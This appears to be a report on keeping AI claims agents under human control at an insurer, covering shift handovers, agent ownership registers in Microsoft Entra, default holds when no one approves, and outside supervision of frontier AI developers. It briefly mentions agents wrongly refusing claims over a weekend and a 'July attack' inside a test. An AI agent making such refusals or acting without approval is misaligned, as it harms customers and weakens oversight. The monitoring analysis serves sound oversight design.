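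He also suggests that when more people appeal against a certain kind of decision, the organisation should treat this as a warning and give the agent less freedom to make that decision. The insurer could require human approval for a class of claims whenever complaints about it doubled. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government automatically raised debts against people on benefits and made it hard for them to get a review. It unlawfully raised about 470,000 debts and later repaid AU$751 million. Donaldson acknowledges that no government has published what such continuous oversight costs, so his claim that it is affordable remains untested.

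### Handing over at the end of a shift

Staffing three posts in three shifts a day means nine daily handovers, and information can be lost at each one. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 14 studies of operations during which one member of the anaesthesia staff took over from another. Patients whose care was handed over were 44% more likely to die in hospital or have a serious complication (margin of error 23% to 69%).

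The handovers may not have caused this. Thirteen of the studies used existing records, and long, difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift. Most adjusted for the operation's length, but that can't remove every difference between patients. The only randomised trial, with 1,772 patients in Germany, found no increase in harm. In another study, operations in which the original person took a short break and then returned had slightly fewer complications. The insurer therefore has no reason to keep monitors at their desks longer to avoid handovers, especially as people caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions.

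Better evidence on how to hand over comes from I-PASS, a method in which the outgoing doctor explains how ill each patient is, summarises the case, lists what still needs doing and describes what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports on its introduction for junior doctors at nine hospitals, along with training and observation. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and preventable harm fell by 30%.

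Handovers took no longer than before. But comparing the same hospitals before and after I-PASS can't prove that it caused the improvement (The Hospitalist, 2015). A good handover note helps only if the next person would otherwise have made a mistake, so better notes may not improve patient outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers and found that the notes were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications hadn't changed significantly.

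Ranking cases by severity is probably the most useful part of I-PASS for the insurer. A 15-minute handover leaves time to discuss about seven of the 1,000 open claims for two minutes each. The outgoing monitor might choose claims with a large payment due overnight or an unresolved alert, and give an instruction for each, such as "if this garage sends a third invoice, hold it". An agent can draft the notes if the outgoing monitor checks them against the record. If each incoming monitor arrives 15 minutes early, the nine daily handovers add about 16 paid hours a week, roughly half of a full-time employee's hours.

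The evening handover needs the most care. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that a doctor on the night shift has more patients, knows few of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues. A night monitor at the insurer is in much the same position.

### When the owner leaves

An owner leaves far less often than a shift ends, so an organisation is more likely to have no routine for it. One approach is to keep a register that links every agent to a person and updates the link when that person goes. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives agents their own accounts, much like those of employees. Microsoft requires each account to have a sponsor, who understands what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. (In Microsoft's terms, an "owner" is a technical administrator, so the sponsor is closer to the insurer's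 accountable owner.)

A sponsor can disable an agent but must ask a technical owner or an administrator to turn it back on, according to Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This rightly makes stopping an agent easier than restarting it. The limit on sponsors is less helpful, since one agent can have up to 100, and some of those can be whole groups. An insurer could fill in the register by listing its entire claims department, without making anyone accountable.

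If an agent's sponsor leaves the company, her manager automatically becomes the sponsor. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is notified of the change unless an administrator has set up notifications. Without them, the agent keeps working with the same permissions, and the manager doesn't know that she is now responsible for it. Another Microsoft page lists the transfer as a task for administrators to select, so it may not be automatic, and a company should test it before relying on it.

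If an agent is transferred to a new owner without her knowledge, the register stays complete, but it would be unfair to blame her for an agent she had never heard of. The insurer could instead require a new owner to read the payment limits, the test results and her predecessor's reasons for both, and then accept the role. A deputy would be in charge until she accepted.

Microsoft handles expiring permissions more safely. An administrator can give an agent access until a set date, and the sponsor receives a warning as the date approaches. According to Microsoft, the agent loses access if the sponsor does nothing. The insurer could shorten the expiry to 14 days whenever an owner left. Someone would then have to renew the agents' access within two weeks, or 1,000 customers' claims would be frozen, which should make it hard to forget to appoint a new owner.

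Surveys suggest that many companies have agents nobody is looking after, though most of the figures come from companies with something to sell. In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about in the previous year, and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. An agent unknown to the security team may have an attentive owner in another department, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how many companies have ownerless agents.

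Other surveys had similar findings. A third of 2,025 office workers didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports that only 10% of chief information officers could describe the basic governance details of every agent in use. Being named as responsible for a system doesn't guarantee control over it either. IBM (2026) reports that two-thirds of the technology chiefs it surveyed were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

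Shared and borrowed accounts make the problem worse. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations in another survey ran agents through shared or generic accounts and that 31% let agents use an employee's own identity. When that employee leaves, the company can close the account, which stops the agent without warning, or leave it open and let the agent keep acting in the employee's name. The insurer may have faced this choice when its claims manager left in September.

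### When nobody answers

IMDA's advice to refuse an action by default when nobody can approve it also applies when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers. Few companies seem to go this far. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope. Another 38% required a person's approval, and 24% required a log entry, which would record a bad payment but not prevent it.

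At the insurer, a request could go first to the monitor, then after ten minutes without a reply to a colleague at another post, and then to the responder on call. If none of them replied within half an hour, the payment system would hold the money. The payment system, rather than the agent, should track the time.

The rule has to put the claim on hold as well as the payment. If the agent rejects the claim when no one responds, the default itself harms the customer, as happened during the weekend of wrongful refusals. Holding a claim can also cause harm. A family whose house floods at midnight needs a hotel room before the morning shift arrives, so the insurer might let agents pay a small fixed sum for emergency accommodation without approval. It has to make that exception in advance, when somebody has time to consider how a fraudster might use it.

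Holding payments overnight also reduces the number of monitors needed. If the eight high-risk agents pause from midnight to 8 a.m., each of their two posts needs 112 hours of cover a week instead of 168, or 3.5 people instead of 5.25. The insurer then needs about 12 monitors in all. It should count the requests that expire unanswered, because a rising number means it has too few people or they can't keep up. Otherwise, managers may respond to complaints about delays by raising the amount agents can pay without approval.

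### Reviewers from outside the company

The insurer's reviewer should report to the board's audit committee, because the head of claims could otherwise hide a bad result. The reviewer still depends on the same company for her salary. Some researchers want outside reviewers for developers of the most capable AI models, because those developers' failures could harm people far beyond their own customers.

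In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at any level and examine new products before launch. They can also decide how to respond to what they find, from giving informal advice to demanding changes. Under his proposal, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could delay a model's release and, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

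Wills mainly argues that rigid rules would soon be out of date, while supervisors could learn as the technology changed. Supervisors could also find out how a company uses its models internally before the public knows those models exist. The July attack supports the second point, since it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 supervisory staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 in total. The same arrangement for five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people. That is a small number for a government, but these people would need skills for which the developers pay very high salaries.

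The pay gap is one reason to fear capture, in which supervisors come to serve the companies they oversee. A supervisor may hope for a job at the company, or may adopt its outlook after years of working with its staff. Broad discretion makes capture harder to detect, because a lenient decision may look like a reasonable judgement. Wills acknowledges this danger, and the risks that supervisors will act arbitrarily or that hackers will target the secrets they hold. He argues that good design can manage these problems, and that public service and real decision-making power will attract some talented people despite the pay.

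Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have several defences. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw, and examine the same issue at several companies at once. Each has drawbacks. Moving a supervisor, for example, discards much of what she knows about a company, which was the reason for assigning her to it. Close supervision also failed to prevent the 2008 banking crisis, in part because supervisors who studied banks one at a time paid too little attention to risks that the banks shared. AI developers could also share a weakness that only someone who compared them would see.

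A voluntary version may arrive sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators from independent organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice things that a visitor on a six-day investigation would miss, but these pledges don't give them a supervisor's legal power to demand documents or delay a release.

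Outside evaluators would also face a different kind of capture. A government supervisor keeps her access whatever she finds, but evaluators who need a company's permission may soften their criticism so that it, or the next company, lets them in. METR admitted to feeling some of this pressure after investigating the July attack. Developers could reduce it by granting access for a fixed term, letting evaluators publish without the company's approval except where security is at stake, and announcing any decision to end access early.
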